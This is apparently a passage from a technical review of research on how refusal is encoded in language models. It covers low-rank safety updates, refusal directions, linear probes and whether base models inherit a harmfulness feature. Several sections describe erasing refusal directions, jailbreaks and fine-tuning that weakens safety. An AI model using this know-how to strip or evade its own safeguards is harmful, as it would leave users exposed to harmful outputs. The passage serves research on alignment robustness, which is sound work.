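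Some of the programs were very short. The base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school mathematics without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 base model to 72.2%. Post-training shortened the programs further. The 7-billion-weight base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. The researchers interpret these results as support for the hypothesis, though their tasks did not include refusal.

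*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim: no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that a model never acquired in pretraining. The program-length experiments don't establish this. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, the best mathematics score was 58.4% for the base model and 82.8% for the post-trained one. Post-training may have added some skill, or the search may have missed a better program for the base model. The comparison is also uneven because the post-training data included practice problems for this test.

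This dispute matters less for refusal than it might seem. An ability that doesn't depend on refusal can survive when refusal is removed, whether the model learned that ability in pretraining or later. Llama 3 70B kept nearly all of its mathematics score when Arditi and colleagues removed its refusal direction, and some of its mathematical skill may well have come from post-training. So although the thin-layer explanation predicts that other abilities will survive, their survival isn't strong evidence that the layer is thin.

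Post-training doesn't necessarily act near the end of the network, after most of the computation is done, as the word "layer" can also suggest. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that it didn't for two kinds of judgment: whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and whether a statement containing a negation is true. For the negated statements, a simple classifier could read the truth almost perfectly from every model's activations, but the answers of several base models didn't reflect it until supervised fine-tuning corrected them.

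Laubrock scored the answers using $d'$, which is 0 when a model can't distinguish true statements from false ones and rises as the model gets better at telling them apart. Fine-tuning raised OLMo 2's score from 0.63 to 3.20. To find out which layers were responsible, Laubrock built hybrids with lower layers from the base model and upper layers from the fine-tuned one. The hybrid scored 3.76 with the first 8 layers from the base model, but only 0.38 with the first 16. The improvement therefore depended mostly on the weights in layers 9–16, in the middle of the network. Post-training made judgments of authorship worse on average, and the weights that mattered for those were in the early layers.

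Another experiment shows that such a change can take little training. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on ordinary conversations plus 2,000 news texts correctly labeled as human or AI writing. On articles from a newspaper that was not in the training data, the model's $d'$ for telling the two apart reached 2.18, compared with about 0 after training on the conversations alone. A classifier could already identify the AI texts from the base model's activations, and it did no better after the training. The labeled examples therefore seem to have taught the model to use information already in its activations. The same training made the answers worse than chance on short chat messages, so it could also teach the model to use that information badly.

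These judgments are not refusals, but together they show that a change can need little new information and still lie deep in the network. They also complicate the idea that post-training affects only how a model uses its existing representations. When Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model at layer 12, those at the statement itself transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how this model represented the statement. In another model, Apertus, the same test never transferred more than 23%.

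### What a thin layer would and wouldn't explain

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, accepts that some refusal behavior is modular in the models tested so far, but cautions that this doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model. It also limits the token-by-token findings of Qi and colleagues to the models and settings they studied. Refusal is only one part of safety. A model can also do harm by agreeing with a user's false beliefs or by cheating on a task, and removing refusal doesn't test whether training against those behaviors is equally thin.

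The evidence supports a limited version of the explanation for refusal. Base models can continue a refusal, and some can tell many harmful requests from harmless ones after training that never pairs a request with a reply. So safety training has relatively little to add, which helps explain why a small change can undo it.

Shallow alignment doesn't predict that a single direction will control refusal. A model could have a separate link from each kind of harmful request to the words "I cannot". Its safety training would be thin in that a few examples could teach it and the model's predictions would differ from the base model's mainly at the first tokens. But erasing the link for fraud would leave refusals about weapons untouched. The links would have to meet eventually because they all lead to the same words, so shallow alignment does make a shared direction likely near the end of the network.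 But it doesn't explain why different kinds of harm would share one earlier.

A change to the weights can also be simple to describe without being low-rank. A program that adds 0.01 to every diagonal entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix is one line long, but the change it makes has a rank and stable rank of 4,096. A rank-one change to the same matrix can take about 8,000 numbers to write down. Many of the efficient programs in the task-complexity study consisted of a small amount of training data, and training on even a little data can alter nearly every weight in a model. The updates in Tülu 3 are a real example of a change that is small by one measure but not by another, since they are sparse but nearly full-rank.

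## Is the weight change made by safety training low-rank?

If the weight update from safety training is low-rank, another low-rank change can reverse it, which would help explain why refusal is easy to remove.

Saying that safety training is low-rank can mean that a low-rank update is enough to make a model refuse, that ordinary training produces such an update when it can change every weight, or that the update lies in directions the model uses only for safety. The evidence for these claims is very uneven. A model that could learn to refuse from a low-rank update might learn it through a higher-rank one when nothing limits the rank. Even a rank-one update can run along a direction that the model also needs for mathematics.

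### How small a low-rank update is

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-one change to it is the product of a column $b$ and a row $a^\top$, each with 4,096 numbers:

$$\Delta W = b\,a^\top.$$

So 8,192 numbers determine the whole change, one for every 2,048 entries in the matrix. For an input $x$, the change adds $b\,(a \cdot x)$ to the output. The row $a$ determines which inputs the change affects, and the column $b$ determines the direction it adds.

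A widely used training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the update:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the update has a rank of at most 8, however long training lasts. It takes 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the full matrix. LoRA can therefore show whether a low-rank update is enough for some behavior, but not what unrestricted training would have done.

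### A low-rank update can strengthen refusal

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. They trained chat models on 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal), each paired with a safe answer. The table gives their results for supervised fine-tuning on this safety data alone.

| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU score | Mathematics score |
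|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None added | 40.05% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | LoRA | 7.80% | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Full | 0.05% | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 18.30% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 |

LoRA achieved most of the gain in safety with little loss of other abilities. Full fine-tuning stopped nearly all the jailbreaks but damaged those abilities much more. Llama's MMLU score of 9.3 is well below the 25 that guessing would give on four-choice questions, so the model can't simply have forgotten the answers. Models trained this way often refused harmless requests.

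The choice of rank had only a slight effect. Very high ranks made the safety gain somewhat smaller, while very low ranks reduced general ability a little more. In a related test on Llama with ranks from 4 to 20, the number of non-negligible singular values (directions in which the update had any real size) always equaled the allowed rank. Varying the rank therefore shows that a few directions are enough, but not that training would use only a few if more were allowed.

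A smaller change can also strengthen refusal, without any training. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, found a refusal direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then made a rank-one change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that each one added more along this direction. Yi 6B refused 99.5% of 550 harmful requests after the change, up from 81.3%, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. That share fell more in the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, from 98.6% to 91.4%, while refusal of harmful requests rose from 90.4% to 99.3%.

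The edit makes a rank-one change to each of dozens of matrices, and all of these changes write to the same direction. That direction was already in the model, and the edit only amplifies it. Abu Shairah and colleagues report that the method also restored refusal in models that other developers had deliberately trained to ignore safety, which suggests that some trace of the direction had survived that training.

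Mou and colleagues also started from chat models that already refused many harmful requests. These two studies are good evidence that a low-rank update can strengthen refusal. Teaching a base model to refuse is harder, because the model also has to learn when to refuse, and may need a higher rank.

### What does unrestricted training change?

Mukherjee and colleagues found nearly full-rank updates in Tülu 3, but its training covered many skills besides safety. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a few directions account for most of the effect of safety training.

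In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied the weight change itself, using small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each prompt combined an operation with some text to apply it to, and the combination determined whether the prompt was unsafe. In English, for example, a request to design a cycle is safe and a request to design a bomb is not, but a request for the history of bombs is safe. The researchers first taught the transformers to follow instructions, then trained them to answer every unsafe combination with the same "null" token. They tried supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and unlearning, which also trains the model away from unwanted answers.

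They then subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it and examined the first MLP matrix in the last two layers. The update responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, mostly through a few input directions. Its output lay largely in what mathematicians call a null space of the original matrix, which here means the directions in which that matrix produced almost no output. A small example shows why this would be useful:

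$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let (1, 1) be a safe input and (2, 0) an unsafe one. The original matrix $W$ maps both to (2, 0), so later layers can't process them differently. The update, which has rank one, adds nothing to the output for the safe input and (0, 2) to the output for the unsafe one, so the outputs become (2, 0) and (2, 2). The second output entry was unused before, so the update can use it without changing the first.

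The activations in the artificial-language models changed correspondingly. After safety training, one direction accounted for about 62% of the variance among activations on unsafe inputs, compared with 12% for safe ones. Jain and colleagues also moved the weights further in the direction that training had moved them. For supervised fine-tuning, the weakest of the methods, this made the model harder to jailbreak without hurting its performance on safe inputs.

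The artificial language may have made the update simpler than it would be in a chat model. Every unsafe prompt had the same one-token answer, so there was little need for a complicated update. Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but they compared the base models with the chat models. That difference includes all of post-training, so it can't show which part of the update came from safety training.

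Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, isolated safety training better, although they measured its effect on activations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct extra training to refuse jailbreaks, which cut its average score for harmful answers from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale where 1 is the worst. For each layer, they then looked for the linear map that best turned the old activations into the new ones:

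$$x_{\text{new}} \approx M x_{\text{old}} + c.$$

If training had changed nothing, $M$ would be the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector as it is. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of $M - I$ therefore measure how much the activations changed in each direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that accounts for a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

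$$k = \min\left\{ r : \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2} \ge \tau \right\}.$$

After supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in each of the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20, and returned to 1 at the last layer. After preference optimization, the effective rank was still rising at the last layer, perhaps because the training answers were more varied. The largest direction predicted refusal well in the later layers. Some smaller directions responded to features of jailbreaks, such as fictional framing or role-play. The researchers linked one of these to recognizing a particular kind of jailbreak.

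This fits the evidence that refusal has one main direction with several contributing features. It is weaker evidence about the weights, because a high-rank weight update can cause a low-rank change in activations. For example, if the inputs vary mostly along one direction, the output change from a full-rank update can also vary mostly along one direction. Low-rank updates can also combine to cause a higher-rank change in activations. If twenty layers each received a different rank-one update, together they could change the activations at layer 20 in twenty directions.

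No one has proven that ordinary safety training makes a low-rank change to a chat model's weights. Better evidence supports the weaker claim that a few directions account for much of what the training does.

### Does safety have weight directions of its own?

Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA puts safety in a separate part of the weights. For each matrix, they compared the eight strongest input directions of the update with the eight strongest of the original weights and recorded the largest similarity. In the matrices where this similarity was highest, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA updates for finance and programming had higher similarities than the safety update and harmed general abilities more.

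The low figure is less remarkable than it looks. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a highest similarity of about 0.06 across a whole model of this kind. The comparison also covers only the eight strongest of the thousands of directions in each original matrix. An update can overlap with none of those eight and still overlap with others that matter for other tasks.

A more direct test is to compare a safety update with the updates from other training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, did this for five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They compared three updates:

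- The alignment update is the difference between a developer's chat model and its base model.
- The useful update comes from training the chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems.
- The harmful update comes from training the chat model on 4,000 harmful answers.

The paper also repeats the comparison with a safety update in place of the alignment update. Training base models only on answers labeled safe produces this update. The resulting models are then trained on the same useful and harmful data as before.

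Their overlap measure works on the main directions of each update. For two updates, let $Q_1$ contain the $k_1$ perpendicular directions that account for a chosen share of the first update's squared size, and let $Q_2$ contain the $k_2$ such directions for the other. The overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}.$$

The score is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if they span the same space. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5. Random subspaces score $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$ on average, where $d$ is the dimension of the full space, so two random planes in 100 dimensions would score about 0.02.

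All the pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, and the useful and harmful updates overlapped the most. If safety had its own directions, the largest overlap should be between the alignment and harmful updates, since one builds up refusal and the other breaks it down, but they were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. Even less expected, the safety update overlapped much more with the useful update than with the harmful one.

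Some of this may be due to how the researchers produced the updates. The useful and harmful updates started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, whereas the alignment update came from a developer's much longer post-training. Two updates that start from the same model may resemble each other even if their training data differ.

The safety update isn't a good guide to where refusal lies in the weights, because it taught the model little refusal. Training on safe answers lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness only from 4.27 to 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the developer's chat model scored 1.74. However, the researchers got similar results after safety training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with preference optimization.

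Ponkshe and colleagues' other experiments don't depend on which pair is closest. They kept only the part of each useful or harmful update that lay along the strongest directions of the alignment update. This part improved mathematics and increased harmfulness more than an equally large part along random directions did. They conclude that these directions strongly affect behavior in general and aren't specific to safety.

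In Llama 2 7B, the alignment directions seem to have mattered more for harm than for mathematics, so they may be partly specialized. The full harmful update raised the harmfulness score by 1.67 points. The part along the strongest half of the alignment directions raised it by 0.87 points, while the part along a random half raised it by 0.35. For mathematics, the full gain was 10 percentage points, and the strongest half produced a gain of 6 points, compared with 5 for a random half.

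The researchers also trained the chat models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and tried to filter out the harm by removing the part of the update that lay along the strongest alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did the mathematics score. Removing these directions lowered the mathematics score more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness no faster. If safety had a separate subspace, they could have removed the harm without losing the mathematics.

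The evidence therefore counts against the claim that safety training uses directions reserved for safety, at least for the strongest directions these methods can find. Wei and colleagues found that about 2.5% of the ranks mattered for refusal but not for general tasks. The two findings are compatible because those ranks need not be the ones that safety training changed most.

### Few sensitive directions instead of a separate subspace

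Refusal could also depend on a few directions because the model's behavior is especially sensitive to changes along them, whatever the rank of the update that created it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe this sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, $F$. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights, the resulting change in the model's answers, measured by the KL divergence, is approximately

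$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

Suppose a model had only two weights and $F$ had 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Changing the first weight by 0.1 would have an effect of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, while the same change to the second would have an effect of 0.005. The first direction has high curvature. If refusal depends on a few such directions, a small change along them is enough to damage it.

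Most directions would then be safe, so training on an unrelated task should rarely do much harm. Yet fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusal. Springer and colleagues propose that training can start out almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then bend toward them. As the weights change, so does the gradient that steers the training. If this produces a steady acceleration $\gamma$ toward a sensitive direction, the distance moved along it after time $t$ is about $\frac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$, as for a falling object. The damage grows with the square of the distance, and therefore with the fourth power of time:

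$$\text{damage} \propto \lambda\gamma^2 t^4,$$

where $\lambda$ is the curvature. Twice as much training would do 16 times as much damage, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse. The proof applies only to the early part of training. It also assumes that the model starts out with ideal refusal behavior, that its sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions and that the acceleration exists.

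The measurements support only parts of this theory. To estimate $F$, the researchers computed gradients on 100 safe answers and compressed them to 4,096 dimensions for each weight matrix. A few directions were much more sensitive than the rest. But if each answer contributes one gradient, a matrix built from 100 of them has rank at most 100, so most of its 4,096 directions would show no sensitivity in any model. Springer and colleagues also note that neural networks typically have a few directions of high curvature. To show that refusal is unusual, they would need a comparison with answers unrelated to safety.

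They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and rated the models' harmfulness from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen3 1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama 3.2 3B's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. For full fine-tuning, a measure of how far each update moved along the sensitive directions separated most of the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones, but it didn't clearly separate them for LoRA. After LoRA training on mathematics or on summarizing conversations, Llama scored 1.10, no higher than before. So their statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful is too strong, and the damage isn't inevitable in practice.

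*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports instead that safety training leaves this sensitivity lower than in a baseline model, and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrates it again in the MLPs of late layers. Both studies find that the sensitive directions can change during training, but they disagree about whether safety training leaves refusal in a region of unusually high curvature. A refusal mechanism could become less sensitive overall and still be much more sensitive in some directions than in others.

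All of this can hold even if the sensitive directions also affect abilities other than refusal. A single weight change could disturb both refusal and mathematics, and training on mathematics could then move the weights in that direction.

### How one direction can control refusal without a safety subspace

The results of Ponkshe and colleagues are compatible with the discovery of a refusal direction, although they looked for distinct safety directions in activations and found none. In their tests, mathematics prompts sometimes overlapped with a set of harmful prompts more than two harmful sets overlapped with each other. Their measure compares the directions over which activations are spread. The refusal direction is instead the difference between the centers of two groups of activations, and those centers can differ even when both groups spread over the same plane.

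Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can strongly influence refusal in a particular model. They dispute that this implies a stable subspace of the weights that affects only safety. A simplified model with two output signals shows why this inference can fail. The first signal makes the model refuse, and the second makes it work through problems carefully. Each kind of training makes a rank-one change to the weights, which adds to the output in a single direction.

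| Training | Change in refusal signal | Change in carefulness signal | Overlap with safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful answers | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Safety training raises both signals here because its example answers are both careful and safe. Its update overlaps equally with the mathematics update and the harmful update, although only the harmful one changes refusal. The overlap measure doesn't show this difference because it compares whole updates, regardless of whether they raise or lower a signal.

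Filtering also fails. Removing the safety direction, (1, 1), from the mathematics update, (0, 1), leaves (−0.5, 0.5). This filtered update has only half of the original's gain in carefulness, and it weakens refusal, which the original did not change.

Refusal in this model still depends on one signal. Erasing it stops every refusal but leaves the carefulness signal unchanged, even though safety training changed both at once.

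## Does refusal depend on one harmfulness feature inherited from pretraining?

A model can better predict pretraining text such as crime novels, fraud warnings and news about weapons if it distinguishes harmful subjects from harmless ones. One hypothesis is that a base model therefore already has an internal signal for harmfulness, and that safety training mainly connects this signal to refusal. Refusals on every topic would then depend on the same signal, and breaking the connection would stop them all.

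The hypothesis would explain why fraud and weapons share a direction well before the last layers, which the thin-layer explanation doesn't. It would also explain how a very small weight update could be enough to produce refusal. A rank-one update adds $b\,(a \cdot x)$ to a layer's output. If $a$ is the direction of the harmfulness feature and $b$ is a direction that leads to words of refusal, the update pushes the model toward refusal when the feature is active. The update doesn't need to contain any information about which requests are harmful.

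There is good evidence that base models represent harmfulness, but it is much less clear whether the same direction controls refusal in the chat models built from them.

### The refusal direction in base models

In an appendix to their study of 13 chat models, Arditi and colleagues looked for the models' refusal directions in four of the corresponding base models. They measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the activations, and found that the base models expressed the direction much as the chat models did. But they didn't add or erase the direction in the base models, so the result doesn't show whether it affects what those models write. They also assumed that refusal develops only in fine-tuning.

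Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) challenged that assumption in *Base LLMs refuse too*. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, according to the paper's summary, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

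The team then added a refusal direction to the base models, which raised refusal of the harmful requests to more than 88%. In Qwen and Gemma, directions from the chat models worked in the base models, and erasing them stopped nearly all the refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training strengthens a mechanism that these two models already had.

LLaMA 1 didn't fit this account as well. Adding a direction made the base model refuse more, but erasing one didn't stop its refusals. In Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, erasing Vicuna's own direction stopped refusals, but erasing the base model's direction didn't. Vicuna refused with long moral explanations, while the base model's refusals were short and blunt. With its own direction added, the base model often claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help, which the researchers call an "incompetent refusal".

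### Harmfulness in models without attention

If models learn to represent harmfulness from text, networks with a different design should learn it too. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied state-space models, which don't use attention to move information between tokens. Instead, each layer keeps a running state and updates it at every token. In Mamba, a family of such models, the update is

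$$s_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)\,s_{t-1} + (\Delta_t B_t)\,x_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the state after token $t$, $x_t$ is the layer's input at that token, and $A$ and $B_t$ are matrices. The step size $\Delta_t$ depends on the input and controls how much the token changes the state. When $\Delta_t$ is close to zero, the state stays almost as it was.

Bosco and Srinivasan trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect harmful prompts from the step size alone. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, the probes scored between 0.89 and 0.99. A model can therefore acquire a readable signal of harmfulness without attention and before any safety training.

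A probe could also score well by picking up on suspicious wording. To test for this, the researchers gave Falcon-Mamba 7B harmful and harmless prompts matched in length and sentence structure. A probe that used only surface features scored 0.54, while one that used the step size scored 0.95 and one that used the layer's output scored 0.99. This is strong evidence that Falcon-Mamba represents more than wording, but weaker evidence that it inherited this from pretraining, because the version tested already refused most harmful requests.

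The hypothesis also requires a single feature for many kinds of harm. To test this, Bosco and Srinivasan trained a probe on all but one of eight categories of prompts, then tested it on the one left out. The average AUROC was 0.95, so different kinds of harm evidently share much of the signal, but the AUROC for the hardest category was only 0.78.

Different models also seem to represent harmfulness similarly. The researchers found a rotation that aligned the activation space of Llama 3.1 8B with that of Falcon-Mamba. A rotation can't stretch or bend a space, so it has little freedom to create a match that wasn't already there. After the rotation, erasing Llama's refusal direction from Falcon-Mamba raised the rate of harmful answers from 10.5% to 44.0%. Erasing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction raised it to 41.5%, while erasing a random direction gave 9.0%.

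Similar pretraining text could explain why two such different networks have matching directions, but so could similar safety training, since both models had already learned to refuse. Repeating the experiment with two base models would separate these explanations for the harmfulness feature, although researchers couldn't learn what controls refusal from a base model that rarely refuses.

### What a linear probe can and can't show

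A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + c).$$

$h$ is the activation, $w$ contains the probe's weights, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $c$, not the language model's weights.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a later layer could easily use. This matters for the hypothesis because a rank-one update can respond to exactly this kind of signal. The probe must be tested on new prompts, because with 4,096 weights and a constant it can usually fit any labels on 4,000 training prompts.

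Even on new prompts, a probe may detect something other than harmfulness. Bosco and Srinivasan trained one set of probes on plain prompts, then tested them on harmless requests placed inside a jailbreak template. In both of their transformers, the probes marked 100% of these requests as harmful because they were responding to the template. Adding harmless requests with templates to the training data fixed the problem in the transformers, but not in one part of a hybrid model.

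A probe can detect harmfulness information that the model doesn't use to refuse. In Falcon-Mamba, for example, the step size perfectly separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, but holding it constant didn't change refusal.

The direction that best detects harmfulness can also differ from the one that controls refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan found that amplifying the probe's direction $w$ didn't control refusal, while amplifying the difference of averages did. One reason is that a good probe favors signals with little noise. If both groups of activations have the same bell-shaped spread, described by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best probe direction is

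$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu - \nu).$$

Suppose the averages differ by (4, 1), and the two entries have variances of 4 and 0.01 and vary independently. Then $w$ is proportional to (1, 100). The probe relies almost entirely on the second entry because that entry varies so little, even though the averages differ mostly in the first. If refusal depends on the first entry, the probe can classify almost perfectly and still point in the wrong direction for controlling refusal.

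### Does the base model's direction control the chat model?

A stricter test of inheritance is to compute a direction in the base model and use it to change the chat model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a direction in each of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the Tülu 3 version after supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's instruction-following model. They then applied all three directions to the instruction-following model.

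| Direction applied to Meta's model | Harmful requests refused after erasing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| From Meta's model itself | 1% | 100% |
| From the supervised fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had very little effect, and its cosine similarity with the other two directions was very low. The result was similar for Gemma 2 9B, where erasing the chat model's own direction lowered refusal from 98% to 0%, but erasing the base model's direction lowered it only to 87%.

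Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. They include Qwen 1.5 0.5B in this conclusion, but its results are mixed. Erasing the base model's direction cut refusal in the chat model from 85% to 13%, almost as much as erasing the chat model's own direction, which cut it to 4%. But adding the base model's direction raised refusal of harmless requests from 3% to only 27%, while adding the chat model's direction raised it to 68%.

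Directions don't always change this much in post-training. Du and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction to find a direction for whether a statement is true. In Llama, the base model's truth direction flipped the answers of Meta's post-trained model about as well as that model's own direction did. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, their effects differed by at most 0.04.

Some of the difference for refusal could come from how the directions were measured. The researchers needed different prompt templates for the base and chat models. In Llama, they also took the base model's direction from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt and the direction for Meta's chat model from the last. The Qwen directions, which transferred best, came from the same layer and token position in both models. But the Gemma directions transferred less well even though they also matched in layer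 and position and their templates differed only slightly, so these mismatches probably don't explain the whole difference.

Tülu 3 and Meta's model were trained separately from the same base model, yet erasing the direction from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 stopped most of the refusals in Meta's model. The two rounds of post-training therefore produced related directions. One possible reason is that the base model made that direction easy to use, even though its own difference of averages points elsewhere. Another is that the two sets of training data contained similar refusals.

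### How the feature can be present when its direction doesn't transfer

Du and colleagues took the direction from the base models and tried it in the chat models. Arditi and colleagues did the reverse in their appendix, and found the chat direction in the base models. The results seem to conflict, but the two studies tested different things.

Suppose the averages for harmful and harmless prompts differ by (10, 1) in the base model, and refusal in the chat model depends only on the second entry, so its direction is (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1. But in the base model, the averages still differ by 1 along the chat direction, so a probe there can separate harmful from harmless prompts if each group varies little in the second entry. The large first entry might come from subject or wording, or it might represent harmfulness itself, since some studies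 find separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

The same geometry explains why the base direction does so little in the chat model. If two directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, erasing one from an activation that lies along the other changes its strength from $s$ to

$$s\,(1 - c^2).$$

With a similarity of 0.1, 99% of the signal remains. Even with a similarity of 0.5, 75% remains, which may be enough to trigger a refusal.

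This could also explain why the Gemma direction seems to transfer from chat to base but not from base to chat. For example, both models might refuse when a signal reaches 1, and a harmful prompt might produce a signal of 1.2 in the base model and 3 in the chat model. Removing a quarter of the signal would then leave 0.9 in the base model, which would answer, and 2.25 in the chat model, which would still refuse. No one has tested this explanation, and the two Gemma experiments used different harmful prompts.

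*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compares the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at several stages of training, which helps show when a direction begins to control refusal. The base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, and erasing its direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them and had a direction that controlled refusal. Erasing the direction had an even larger effect at later checkpoints, although the directions remained closely aligned.

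Labunets cautions that the checkpoints differ in data, objectives and optimization, so the comparison can't show what caused any of these changes. The result for the base model is also hard to interpret, because erasure would have little effect on a model that seldom refuses, even if the model had a direction that could cause refusals. Adding the final model's direction to the base model would be a better test.

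A harmfulness feature can also be fully present in a base model without affecting refusal. In a minimal example, refusal strength is the harmfulness signal multiplied by a connecting weight, so the signal has no effect when that weight is zero.

| Model | Signal on a harmful prompt | Connecting weight | Strength of refusal | Strength after erasing the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
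| Chat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In the simplest form of the hypothesis, safety training changes one weight connecting the harmfulness feature to refusal and leaves the feature itself unchanged. A probe would then detect harmful prompts equally well in the base and chat models, but only the chat model would have a working refusal direction. This is compatible with both the Mamba probes and the OLMo checkpoints.

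Llama and Gemma fit the simplest form of this explanation less well, because in the example the same direction would work in both the base and post-trained models. Either post-training turned the controlling direction away from the base model's, or the subtraction picked out something other than the feature that safety training used. The evidence supports a weaker version, in which pretraining supplies most of the information about harmfulness and safety training largely determines which direction controls refusal. The inherited information makes it easier for a small update to teach refusal, but it doesn't by itself explain why one direction controls it.

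### Where do base models' refusals come from?

Refusals by base models suggest that pretraining also builds the connection between harmfulness and refusal. This is limited evidence for full inheritance, because how often a base model refuses depends heavily on how its reply begins. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested an OLMo base model with different opening words. The model gave harmful answers to 42.4% of unsafe requests after one version of "Okay" and to 0.2% after another that differed only in spacing and punctuation. When the reply opened with an apology, the model also refused harmless requests, such as one about stopping a Python program.

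Some apparent refusals also reflect a lack of ability. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that a model without further tuning refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, and a judge rated 96.2% of these refusals as low quality. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts, because it could hardly write anything useful in Hausa. The incompetent refusals of LLaMA 1 may have a related origin, since Kissane and colleagues suggest that people online often write that they can't help because they don't know how.

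Pretraining data may also contain refusals by other chat models. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were released after ChatGPT, so their web data could include its replies. Readers of *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Qwen 2's developers had included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. If they are right, the pretraining data for Qwen 1.5, the model with the strongest evidence of inheritance, already included examples of how an assistant behaves.

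ChatGPT's replies in pretraining data can't fully explain why base models refuse, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests and its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. According to a comment under *Base LLMs refuse too*, Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public, refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain template and all of them when the prompt described a conversation with a helpful and polite assistant. But many of those refusals were incompetent, so they are weak evidence of a link between harmfulness and refusal.

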